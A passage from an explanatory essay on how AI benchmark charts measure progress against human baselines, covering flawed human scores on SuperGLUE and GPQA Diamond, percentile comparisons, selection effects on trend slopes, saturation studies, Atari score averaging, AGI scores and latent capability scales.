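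Systems can do better than people on questions whose marked answers are wrong, because they trained on thousands of examples from the same source as the test and could pick up its quirks along with the language. Declerck and colleagues cite an earlier study of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, by Nangia and Bowman, who looked only at the questions on which five human annotators all agreed. On these, people's scores improved relative to the systems' by more than 3 points on average. Part of that gain comes from the selection itself, because questions on which everyone agrees are the ones people find easy. The stronger evidence is that on some tasks the systems did worse on these clear questions than on the full test, which included ambiguous and wrongly marked ones.

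For the tasks in *SuperGLUE* that had no human score yet, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) hired crowd workers to provide one. The workers practised on up to 30 examples with the answers provided, and only those who did at least as well as the median went on to the real test. The human scores on these tasks therefore represent the better half of these crowd workers after a little practice, rather than the average person.

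Wang and colleagues also tried tasks that they later rejected, including several on which BERT, a language model of the time, beat or nearly matched the people tested. On PAWS-Wiki, where the task is to judge whether two similar sentences mean the same, BERT scored 91.9% and the crowd workers 84%. Wang and colleagues called their human baselines "admittedly conservative", pointing to the clarity of their instructions and the engagement of the workers, and did not claim that BERT was better than people at recognising paraphrases. If they had kept the task, its curve on a progress chart would have started above the human line.

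Most of the faults that Declerck and colleagues found lower the human line. Voting raises it, and small samples can move it either way. The researchers conclude that there was no real evidence in 2023 that language models were superhuman, but that they can't claim people were better either, because nobody had compared the two properly.

### The two expert figures for GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark used as the example for the formulas, poses a difficulty because it has two expert baselines, 81.2% and 69.7%. Both come from people with doctoral training who answered the questions.

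The higher figure dates from the creation of the benchmark. The full GPQA set has 448 questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* reports that experts scored 65% on it, or 74% after an adjustment for problems they identified in retrospect. Highly skilled people from other fields scored 34%, although they spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web. The creators then selected the 198 Diamond questions, keeping those that the experts had answered correctly and most of the non-experts had not. According to Vals AI, a company that tests models, at most one of three non-experts could have answered a Diamond question correctly.

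If the creators had applied this rule strictly, the experts would have scored 100% on the selected questions, so the actual rule must have been somewhat looser. Even so, the selection clearly raised the experts' score, just as removing the exam questions that a class got wrong would raise the class average without the students learning anything. The same selection lowered the non-experts' score to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On a chart that used these non-experts as the human baseline, a program that picked answers at random would be at 114% of human performance.

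The lower figure comes from OpenAI, which recruited its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions before it released o1 in September 2024. According to Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, an excerpt from a news report, the company said these experts scored just under 70%. OpenAI has since used 70% as the expert baseline, compared with 92% for its model GPT-5.2. The experts had no part in choosing the questions, so they would probably do worse than the original group. Their score is the better estimate of how a new expert would do on this test.

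OpenAI's expert baseline is also the less well documented one. The text of OpenAI's announcement describes the group only as experts with PhDs, without giving their number, their time limit or the tools they could use. A company about to announce that its model beats experts also has little incentive to get the best out of them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that would fill such gaps. Developers who use a human baseline would describe whom they tested and how they recruited them, give the human results, list any differences from the AI's test and explain how they got people to perform. The standard is for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the same considerations to apply in other areas.

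The choice between the two baselines changes the position of the 93% result, the best of 2025, on every scale:

| | Baseline 81.2% | Baseline 69.7% |
|---|---|---|
| Percent-of-human | 115% | 133% |
| Gap-closed | +0.28 | +0.76 |
| Chance-corrected | 121% | 152% |
| Error ratio | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| First model above the line | o3, late 2024 | o1, September 2024 |

The gap-closed figure almost triples because the baseline enters that formula twice. Lowering the baseline by 11.5 points increases the model's lead from 11.8 to 23.3 points and shrinks the unit of the scale, the distance from GPT-4's 39% to the baseline, from 42.2 to 30.7 points. On the percent-of-human scale, the change is 18 points. With the higher baseline, the whole advance from o3 to the best model of 2025 is only 7 points on that scale, so a reader comparing two charts that use different experts could easily mistake the change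 of experts for more than a year's progress.

The last row of the table shows how OpenAI's o1 and o3 could both be the first model to pass the experts. The lead was also uneven for o1, which scored about 93% in physics but only about 65% in chemistry, below the experts' overall average. Perhaps the experts also found chemistry harder, but OpenAI's text has no expert scores by subject. OpenAI cautioned that the result didn't make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

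### Ranking a model among people

A percentile compares a model with a group of people rather than with a single human line. It gives the share of the group that scored lower than the model, so it depends on who is in the group. The best-known example is the American bar exam, on which OpenAI put GPT-4 in the 90th percentile when it released the model. One Useful Thing describes a later re-analysis that found several problems with this comparison. The re-analysis concluded that GPT-4, with the right prompting, would be in the 69th percentile of all test-takers and the 48th percentile of those who passed.

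The last two ranks can describe the same answers. GPT-4 passed, so everyone who scored higher also passed. These people make up 31% of all test-takers and 52% of those who passed, which implies that about 60% of test-takers passed (0.31 / 0.52). Leaving out the other 40% removes only people who scored lower than GPT-4 and lowers its rank by 21 percentile points. One could truthfully report that GPT-4 did better than two thirds of test-takers or slightly worse than the typical test-taker who passed.

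OpenAI's announcement of o1 contains a similar pair of ranks. A version of the model with extra training for programming contests did better than 93% of the competitors on Codeforces, a contest website that anyone can join. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where countries send their best school students, it ranked in the 49th percentile. The problems and rules also differed, so the stronger competitors account for only part of the drop.

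Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) try to solve the problem by specifying the comparison group in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework. They propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would do the same tasks as the AI system with the same instructions and tools. The researchers would then report what percentage of the sample the system beats on each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and attention.

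This would be much clearer than "human performance", and it would show the spread among people, which a single line on a chart hides. It suits abilities that most adults use. It would tell us little on an expert test such as GPQA, where skilled non-experts with web access scored only 34%. A representative sample would probably score close to guessing, so any competent model would rank near the top. It would also take far more people than the baselines described so far, because in a sample of 100 the 99th percentile depends on one person.

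### When a rough baseline is good enough

Someone who follows AI closely may feel that these objections miss the larger picture. If a model beats every reasonable comparison group, it hardly matters which one set the human line. One model can also be better than another regardless of how people score. One Useful Thing takes this view of benchmarks in general, arguing that they show rapid gains in ability despite their flaws.

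The first half of this reply holds for some benchmarks. On MATH, o1 scored 94.8%, above both the PhD student's 40% and the medallist's 90%, so the choice between those two baselines no longer affects the verdict, though two people are a small sample. On GPQA Diamond, the model score of 93% is above both expert figures, and far above the 65% and 74% that experts scored on the full set.

If five experts who each score 81.2% voted on every question and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 95% of the time, compared with the model's 93%. With experts who score 69.7%, the majority would be right about 83% of the time. Real experts share some of their errors, so the 95% figure is probably too high. Still, a vote of five is a reasonable baseline, and HellaSwag uses one. The GPQA result supports the claim that the best models beat the average expert at these questions,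 but it doesn't show whether they beat a panel.

The reply fails when the model's score falls between two plausible baselines. GPT-4o scored between the crowd workers and the experts on MMLU, and o4-mini scored between the average team and all the teams combined on the FrontierMath problems. The reply also fails on BoolQ, where the best system's score falls within the uncertainty of a single baseline. A rough baseline is therefore most misleading around the time models overtake it, which is also when the headlines appear.

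The second half of the reply, about trends, is correct for plain scores. GPQA Diamond scores rose by 54 points from GPT-4 to the best model of 2025, and that rise does not depend on any fact about human experts. One Useful Thing also compared ten models' MMLU scores with their ratings on a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. The correlation was 0.89, and neither measure involves a human baseline.

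On a gap-closed chart, though, the baseline affects the slope as well as the height. The same 54-point gain is a rise of 1.28 units with the 81.2% baseline and 1.76 units with the 69.7% baseline, so the second curve is 37% steeper. Anyone who concludes from such a chart that AI is improving faster in science than in reading is partly comparing the people who took the two tests.

The faster models improve, the less a wrong human baseline shifts the date when they appear to pass humans. On GPQA Diamond in 2024, the 11.5-point gap between the two groups of experts shifted that date by about three months. The gap between ordinary people and experts is larger. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that, on technical and scientific benchmarks, the best models passed average humans in late 2022 and domain experts in 2025.

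## How starting points and the choice of tests shape the trend

The newer curves on these charts rise more steeply than the older ones, and many readers conclude that AI is overtaking people faster and faster. Henshall's TIME article made that claim in a heading. Stanford HAI writes in the 2026 AI Index that in software engineering and computer use "the pace of improvement is rapidly accelerating".

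Stanford HAI cites as evidence of acceleration that models went from about 60% to close to 100% of the human baseline on SWE-bench Verified between 2024 and 2025. That is one rate of improvement, and showing acceleration requires at least two. Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to measure two, so readers compare the slopes of old and new tests' curves. But several features of the charts would make the newer curves steeper even if models improved at a constant rate.

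### The starting point

On the gap-closed scale, a curve's average slope up to the human line is one unit divided by the number of years the models took to reach it, regardless of how many points they gained.

Suppose people score 90% on two tests, and models gain 10 points a year on both. The earliest model scored 70% on the first test and 30% on the second. A year's gain closes half the initial gap to the human score on the first test but only a sixth on the second, so models take two years to match people on one and six years on the other. On a chart of the share of the gap closed, the curve for the first test is three times as steep, although models gained points at the same rate on both.

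MMMU and OSWorld show the same effect in real data. On MMMU, the frontier score rose from 59.4% to 78.2%, which closed 81% of the gap to the human baseline of 82.6%. On OSWorld, it rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, which closed 90% of the gap to the students' 72.4%. The two gains would look similar on a gap-closed chart, but models gained almost three times as many points on OSWorld. The difference is visible on the percent-of-human scale, where MMMU rises from 72% to 95% and OSWorld from 17% to 92%.

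For its gap-closed chart, Contextual AI started from the best model score in the paper that introduced each benchmark. The bottom of the scale therefore depends on which models that paper tested. If the best reported score is 30% on a test where people score 90%, and an existing model that wasn't tested would have scored 60%, the curve will cover half the gap as soon as somebody runs that model, even if no model has improved.

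### The date on which a curve begins

A curve begins when somebody publishes the test, which may be long after researchers started working on the ability it tests. The chart leaves out any earlier years in which models made little progress.

The ARC-AGI puzzles show how much a test's publication date affects the slope of its trend line. The first version appeared in 2019, the second in 2025 and the third, which consists of small puzzle games, in March 2026. ARC Prize, the organization that runs these benchmarks, lists scores of 98.5%, 95.0% and 99.95% on the three versions for OpenAI's GPT-6 in September 2026. A straight line from each version's publication to that month spans about seven years for the first, about a year and a half for the second and half a year for the third. Each line is much steeper than the one before, even though all three end at the same model's scores. The real curves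 bend because earlier models had already come close to the maximum on the older puzzles.

The third score also depends on the harness. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, and 62.7% with the standard harness that ARC Prize uses to compare models. Even the lower score is far above the best score at the test's release six months earlier, which was about 0.5%.

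Counting only the tests that models have already passed creates a further bias. Suppose that half of all benchmarks take models two years to pass and the other half take eight, and that this never changes. For benchmarks from 2010, the average is five years. By 2026, models have passed only the quick half of the benchmarks from 2023, so the average among those passed is two years. Models seem to pass the newer benchmarks two and a half times as fast, although the true pace hasn't changed. Medical statisticians avoid this error by including patients who are still alive in the calculation, and one could do the same with benchmarks that models haven't passed.

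### Which tests people make and which ones reach a chart

A new benchmark isn't very useful if current models already do well on it, so its makers look for questions that those models get wrong. Stanford HAI describes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, as built to be hard for AI and favorable to human experts. Selecting questions this way can lower the first score on the curve.

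In an invented example, models A and B each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, and 500 of those are the same questions. A benchmark-maker tests A and keeps only the 400 questions A got wrong. On the new benchmark, A scores 0% and B scores 25%. If B comes out a few months after A, the chart shows a 25-point gain between two models that scored the same on the original questions.

The selection can also leave a test with questions of similar difficulty. A steadily improving model will then fail nearly all of them for a long time and solve nearly all of them soon afterwards. On a test that mixes easy and hard questions, the same model's score would rise gradually.

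How hard an ability is to score also affects whether it ends up on a chart. Stanford HAI acknowledges that its comparison with humans covers tasks that "can be structurally evaluated". Robots succeed at 89.4% of the tasks in RLBench, a simulated benchmark, but at only 12% of real household tasks, and neither result is on the chart. A simulation can run thousands of trials without supervision, whereas a household test needs a robot, a home and somebody to check the result.

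*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) provides the most extensive evidence on which benchmarks become popular. It draws on results for 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded them. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Among language datasets that first appeared in the collection in 2018, the most popular 22% were used in as many papers as all the others combined.

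Ott and colleagues then compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own public leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones, and 50% had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20% of the unpopular ones. Practical need seems to matter less. In an earlier study, the same group asked which tasks clinicians wanted to automate and found no benchmarks for the most urgent ones, such as help with documentation.

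A benchmark's popularity can make its curve steeper, because more researchers try to beat the record. A curve may be flat because the technology has stopped improving, because scores have reached the test's ceiling, or because nobody is trying to improve them. Charts of well-known benchmarks mostly leave out the neglected ones.

Editors also remove curves that have gone flat. In Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), Vanessa Parli of the AI Index's steering committee explains that the team examined some 50 benchmarks and included just over 20 in that year's report. Most of the benchmarks showed little progress, and the team left some out for that reason. The best ImageNet score, for example, rose only 0.1 points in 2022, from 91% the year before. Many of these benchmarks had little room left for improvement, so their flat curves didn't mean that AI had stalled. But if editors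 keep replacing saturated tests with new ones, the right-hand side of the chart will always be full of rising curves.

### What a neglected test would add

Until recently, few AI developers paid much attention to reading analog clocks. *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), which introduced the Molmo family of image-and-text models, reports that most published training data for such models lacked clock-reading examples. A specialized clock-reading model did better than Molmo, so the task was within the reach of the technology of the time.

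In September 2025 Alek Safar released ClockBench, which has 180 clock faces. According to its leaderboard page, *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model must first decide whether a clock shows a valid time and, if so, report it. In further questions, it must add or subtract time, turn a hand or convert to another time zone. Illingworth's newsletter essay *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) gives the launch scores for five people and eleven models, along with the latest scores.

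| Date | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| March 2026 | 50.6% | about 90% |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | 90.7% |

On a percent-of-human chart, ClockBench would have started at 15% in 2025, a year after o3 passed the experts on GPQA Diamond. By September 2026 it would have reached 74%, though the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol Max, still made about 3.6 times as many errors as people.

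Adding the ClockBench curve would correct the impression that AI has reached the human level nearly everywhere. It would not suggest that progress is slow, because the best score rose by 53 points in a year. Reading clocks was a neglected ability until somebody published ClockBench, whose leaderboard covered 36 models by September 2026.

Illingworth thinks the gap closed because clock reading had become a benchmark. Model scores from early 2026 fit this view. On MMMU, which tests general understanding of images, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 83.9%. On ClockBench they scored 32.2% and 8.9%. If clock reading depended only on general skill with images, two models this close on MMMU should also be close on ClockBench. Different amounts of training on clock reading would explain the spread, although developers rarely publish what they train on.

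In an experiment that Stanford HAI describes, researchers trained models on 5,000 artificial clock images. The models improved on familiar styles but still failed on real photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. Models that confused the two hands also became worse at judging their direction, so the researchers attributed the failures more to how models combine visual cues than to a lack of data. The later gains on ClockBench may therefore come from better vision as well as more training on clocks.

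The choice of clock test would also have changed the curve's starting point. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* mentions an earlier Chinese study in which GPT-4o got 54.8% on tasks that included reading clocks and gauges. On a University of Edinburgh test with 62 clock images, the best model got 22.6%. A chart of "clock reading" could have started at about 55%, 23% or 13%.

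### What studies of saturation found

Ott and colleagues also used a program to group benchmarks' record curves by similarity in shape. They included only curves with at least five records over at least a year, which left 1,079 curves from 654 benchmarks.

| Shape of the curve | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early growth, then little or none | 378 | 35% |
| Little growth, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

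A fast rise to the human line is the most prominent pattern in the charts, but it was far from the only one. Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on benchmarks was rather unpredictable. Their data ends in mid-2021, before the current generation of general models, and by their own estimate includes only about a third of all record results. They also had no human baselines for most benchmarks, so they measured each gain as a share of the distance between the first record and the latest one. On that scale, a benchmark whose record rose from 10% to 12% shows the same total progress as one whose record rose from 10% to 90%.

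Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 text benchmarks, in the sense that the best models have become indistinguishable. They took the scores of the top five models on each benchmark and compared the lead of the first over the fifth with the uncertainty of that lead:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of their difference, roughly the gap that chance could easily produce. If the lead is small compared with the standard error, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high or very high saturation.

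This count depends heavily on how the index treats test length. The standard error shrinks as a test gets longer, and a few benchmarks in the sample were enormous. To keep these from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root. For a test with 198 questions on which the best model scores 93% and the fifth scores 90%, the index is 0.92, or "very high", with the square root, but 0.32, near the bottom of "moderate", with the full number of questions. When they compared the two methods, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The study is therefore better evidence for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

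Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently. The link with the number of questions is partly built into the formula, since more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index. The link with age is weaker than the finding suggests, as 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and this trend was not statistically significant.

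More than two fifths of the newest benchmarks could no longer separate the best models. This doesn't show that benchmarks saturate faster than they used to, because the study doesn't record when the old ones became saturated. Some of them may also have saturated within two years.

Many benchmark-makers keep their test data secret to prevent models from training on it. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a large benefit. They also found no meaningful difference between multiple-choice tests and tests that require a written answer. That result is more reliable because it compares 28 multiple-choice benchmarks with 31 written-answer benchmarks of similar age.

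Benchmarks made by experts were less saturated than those made by crowd workers. The crowd workers' benchmarks were also older, which explains part of the difference, but the expert-made ones were less saturated even at comparable ages. The study gives ARC-AGI as one example of a durable benchmark, but in ARC Prize's results for September 2026, four models are tied at 98.5% on its first version. Expert design seems to have delayed saturation there without preventing it.

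### From specialized systems to general models

The early and late curves also measure different kinds of achievement. For the tests in the 2021 Dynabench figure, researchers usually trained a system on examples of the task. After GPT-3 showed that a language model could pick up a task from a few examples in its instructions, testers increasingly gave models only a few examples or none. This is harder, and Contextual AI noted that it made the newer curves slightly less steep, so in this respect the charts understate recent progress.

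Researchers once had to spend time building a system for each new test, but now a company can run its latest general model on dozens of tests before release. A single release can raise many curves at once. Eleven steep curves on a chart may reflect the same few improvements, so they are weaker evidence than eleven separate advances would be.

Changing the harness can make a curve jump even when the model stays the same. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the benchmark's public tasks with the official harness. When OpenAI let the model keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history as it played, the score rose to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, which would put the model at 28% of human performance before the change and 80% after.

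### How much of the acceleration is real

FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems, is some of the best evidence that models have recently improved very fast. Its first scores were very low, so a high starting point can't explain the rise.

| Best model or model tested | Set of problems | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best at launch, July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
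| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Corrected | 97.6% |

The first and last scores come from the news outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the last one to 98%. The middle two come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

The last step in the table is somewhat too large because Epoch AI corrected errors in the problems in June 2026, which raised scores across the board, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions, but GPT-5.4 Pro's results show no sign that this access helped raise scores. It solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had not seen, though both sets are small.

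Humanity's Last Exam also started low, and its best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, has also risen faster since 2024, so there is good reason to think some of the acceleration is real.

The human-relative charts give less support to the claim that AI overtakes people ever faster. Models passed the human baseline on GLUE about a year after its release in 2018. SuperGLUE was released in 2019, and models passed its human baseline around the start of 2021. On GPQA Diamond, they took about a year, from 2023 to late 2024. Models had needed decades on some earlier tests, so the charts show a large change around 2018, and Ott and colleagues found that large gains in language tasks clustered somewhat in 2018 and 2019. After that, the curves stay steep without clearly getting steeper.

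The better argument for continued acceleration is that the models did harder tasks in that year. In 2018 and 2019, researchers trained systems for language exercises that ordinary people could do. Five years later, a general model outscored experts on doctoral-level science questions. A year of work on the second task probably represents much more progress than a year on the first, but the two curves look alike because the gap-closed scale gives both tests the same range. Measuring the difference would require a scale that accounts for how hard each test is.

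## Combining many tests into a single number

Readers of a chart with a dozen curves have to form their own overall impression. Researchers who want a single number for a system's ability can average its rescaled scores or estimate a common scale that accounts for how hard each test is. Averaging is simpler, but it has problems, which are easiest to see in the video games AI researchers have used as a benchmark since the early 2010s.

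### Atari games and the human tester

The games come from the Atari 2600, a home console of the 1970s and 1980s. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced them as a benchmark, notes that each game has its own scoring scale. A human reference player scores about 12 points in Boxing and about 37,000 in Battle Zone, so an average of raw scores would mostly reflect performance in Battle Zone. The paper therefore proposes rescaling each game's scores before combining them.

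DQN, a program DeepMind published in 2015, learned 49 of these games from the screen and the score alone, and its developers compared it with a professional games tester. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* describes the chance-corrected scale they used, with random play at 0% and the tester at 100%. A result on this scale is now called a human-normalised score. Researchers later settled on a set of 57 games, and many still use the tester's scores as the human baseline.

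Exam scores stop at 100%, but in many Atari games a good player can keep collecting points almost indefinitely. The table shows how this affects an average. It combines the reference scores listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) with results from *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) for Agent57, another DeepMind system, early in its training.

| Game | Random play | Human tester | Agent57 after 1 billion frames | Human-normalised score |
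|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 228 | 7,128 | 3,094 | 42% |
| Amidar | 6 | 1,720 | 330 | 19% |
| Battle Zone | 2,360 | 37,188 | 19,066 | 48% |
| Gopher | 258 | 2,413 | 9,760 | 441% |
| Q*bert | 164 | 13,455 | 3,807 | 27% |

The mean is 115%, which suggests that Agent57 was already slightly better than the tester, although the tester beat it at four of the five games. Gopher alone contributes 88 of the 115 points. The median, the middle score when all five are in order, is 42%. The capped mean, which counts every score above 100% as 100% and every score below 0% as 0%, is 47%. The three measures still disagree when Assault, Asterix and Bank Heist are added, with a mean of 105%, a median of 44% and a capped mean of 52%.

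The three averages can also rank systems differently. The next table sets Agent57's five scores beside those of two invented players.

| Player | Scores on the five games | Mean | Median | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57, early in training | 42, 19, 48, 441, 27 | **115** | 42 | 47 |
| Invented player A | 0, 0, 110, 110, 110 | 66 | **110** | 60 |
| Invented player B | 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90 | 90 | **90** |

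Each player comes first on a different measure. Agent57 has the highest mean because of a single game, and player A has the highest median despite having learned nothing in two games. Player B has the highest capped mean without beating the tester in any game.

### Agent57 and all 57 games

The same disagreement appeared in published results. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the fully trained system as the first to beat the human baseline on all 57 games, and compared it with earlier DeepMind systems, including MuZero and Never Give Up (NGU).

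| | Agent57 | MuZero | NGU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766% | 5,662% | 3,422% |
| Median | 1,933% | 2,382% | 1,360% |
| Capped mean | 100% | 89.9% | 95.1% |
| Games above the human baseline | 57 | 51 | 51 |

MuZero has the highest mean and the highest median, but the lowest capped mean. Its score of 27,469% on Beam Rider adds 482 percentage points to its mean over 57 games. A system that matched that score and played the other 56 games at random would still average almost five times the human level. In Skiing, the human tester came close to the best possible result, so perfect play would score only 108% and add less than 2 points to the mean. A plain mean therefore gives the most weight to the games in which the tester left the most room for improvement.

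The median avoids this problem but ignores nearly half the games. With 57 games, it is the 29th score from the bottom, and the 28 scores below it could all fall to zero without changing it. MuZero did no better than random play in the game Venture, but its median doesn't reflect that. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) describes how developers can also exploit the median by tuning a system on the games whose scores are near the middle.

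The capped mean shows how far a system falls short of the human level. MuZero and NGU both fell short of the tester in six games, but their capped means imply that NGU averaged about 53% of the human level in its six, and MuZero only about 4%. However, the capped mean ignores how far a score exceeds the human level. On the five games in the first table, Agent57's scores eventually rose to between 1,673% and 4,572%, but its capped mean stopped at 100%.

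Many researchers now use a compromise, the interquartile mean. *Hadamard Representation* (2024) defines it as the average of the scores left after discarding the highest and lowest quarters. *Random Latent Exploration for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses it on the recommendation of Agarwal and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that a few extreme results hardly affect it. With one score for each of 57 games, it averages the middle 29, while the median uses only one. It is a good choice for comparing learning methods, but it can't show whether a system beats people at every game. For example, it discards all six games in which MuZero fell short of human performance, because they are in the bottom quarter.

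The claim that Agent57 beat the human tester at all 57 games needs some qualification. The same method, with the same settings, learned each game separately, so no single trained player could beat the tester at all of them. For each game, Badia and colleagues reported the system's highest average score at any point in training. Agent57 needed 5 billion frames to pass the tester on 51 games and 78 billion to do so on Skiing, the last one. At the console's 60 frames a second, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of continuous play.

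The human baseline was also fairly low. In 2019, Toromanoff and colleagues proposed comparing systems with human world records instead of a tester's scores. Badia and colleagues cite them when conceding that the usual baseline may underestimate what people can do. They also accept that every existing method was still far from the best possible play in some games. A capped mean of 100% therefore means that a system has matched one reference player in every game, not that it has solved the games.

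### Ten abilities and one AGI score

Some attempts to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full breadth of human mental abilities, also use averages of this kind. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose a score on which 100% represents a well-educated adult. The score gives a 10% weight to each of ten broad abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence. A system earns points by passing tasks modelled on psychologists' tests for people.

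| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The score is a capped mean in which each ability can contribute at most 10 points. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics, so a successor that did research-level mathematics would score no higher there. The cap suits a definition of *general* intelligence, which shouldn't let exceptional strength in one field make up for a gap in another.

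The cap only partly solves that problem, because a zero lowers a system's total by just 10 points. GPT-5 scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores instead of the total alone. They also acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. If memory storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 51%. If memory storage didn't count, GPT-5 would score 63%.

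Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes an average that penalises gaps. It uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

mean with exponent p = (average of all sᵖ)^(1/p)

Here s stands for each ability's score. With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores. With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the more the weakest ability affects the result. For a system that scores 100% on one ability and 25% on another, the three means are 62.5%, 50% and 40%. Fourati averages the means for every p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

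The 7% figure is correct for the published scores. For GPT-5, Fourati starts from an ordinary mean of 58%, although the ten scores in the table add up to 57. Using the published scores gives a final figure of about 23%, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

The treatment of zeros matters much more. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, whatever the other scores are. To prevent this, Fourati replaces each zero with what is in practice 0.0001%. No memory test could distinguish 0.0001% from 1%, but using 1% instead would raise GPT-5's score from 23% to about 36%.

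Fourati defends the stricter scores by noting that they are close to results on hard reasoning tests. For example, GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which is closer to the stricter 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because percentages from different tests aren't on a common scale. Models have since reached 95% on ARC-AGI-2, but that doesn't mean AGI is 95% complete.

The criticism of the ordinary mean still holds, because a system that can't form lasting memories isn't halfway to a human mind in any useful sense. But readers can't tell from a single number whether a low score comes from one missing ability or from mediocrity in all ten, which they can easily see when the ten scores are listed separately.

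### Estimating ability and difficulty together

An average also requires every model to take every test, and it counts a point on an easy test as much as a point on a hard one. A latent capability scale deals with both problems by using many models' scores to estimate how capable each model is and how hard each test is. "Latent" means that nobody observes these quantities directly.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built such a scale at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. They borrowed the idea from the statistics of school exams, which place pupils and questions on one axis. Their model gives every AI system a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the score as

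score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This function is an S-shaped curve. When a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. The score stays close to 0% far below that level and close to 100% far above it. The slope describes how quickly the score rises in between. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can solve one of them can solve most of the others.

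The table applies the formula to four OpenAI models on two benchmarks, using Ho and colleagues' capability estimates. One benchmark is WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, and has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The other is an invented hard test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | Predicted score on WinoGrande | Predicted score on the hard test |
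|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 85% | 5% |
| o1 | 2.28 | 91% | 29% |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

Progress looks slow on one test and very fast on the other, but both columns correspond to the same gain of 1.05 units on the latent scale.

### How the tests are joined

Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through a third model that links them. The reasoning is easiest to follow in log-odds, because the formula makes a score's log-odds equal to α(C − D). Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 1:

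1. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty.
2. Model B scores 88% on the easy test. The log-odds of 88% are 2, so B is 2 units above A.
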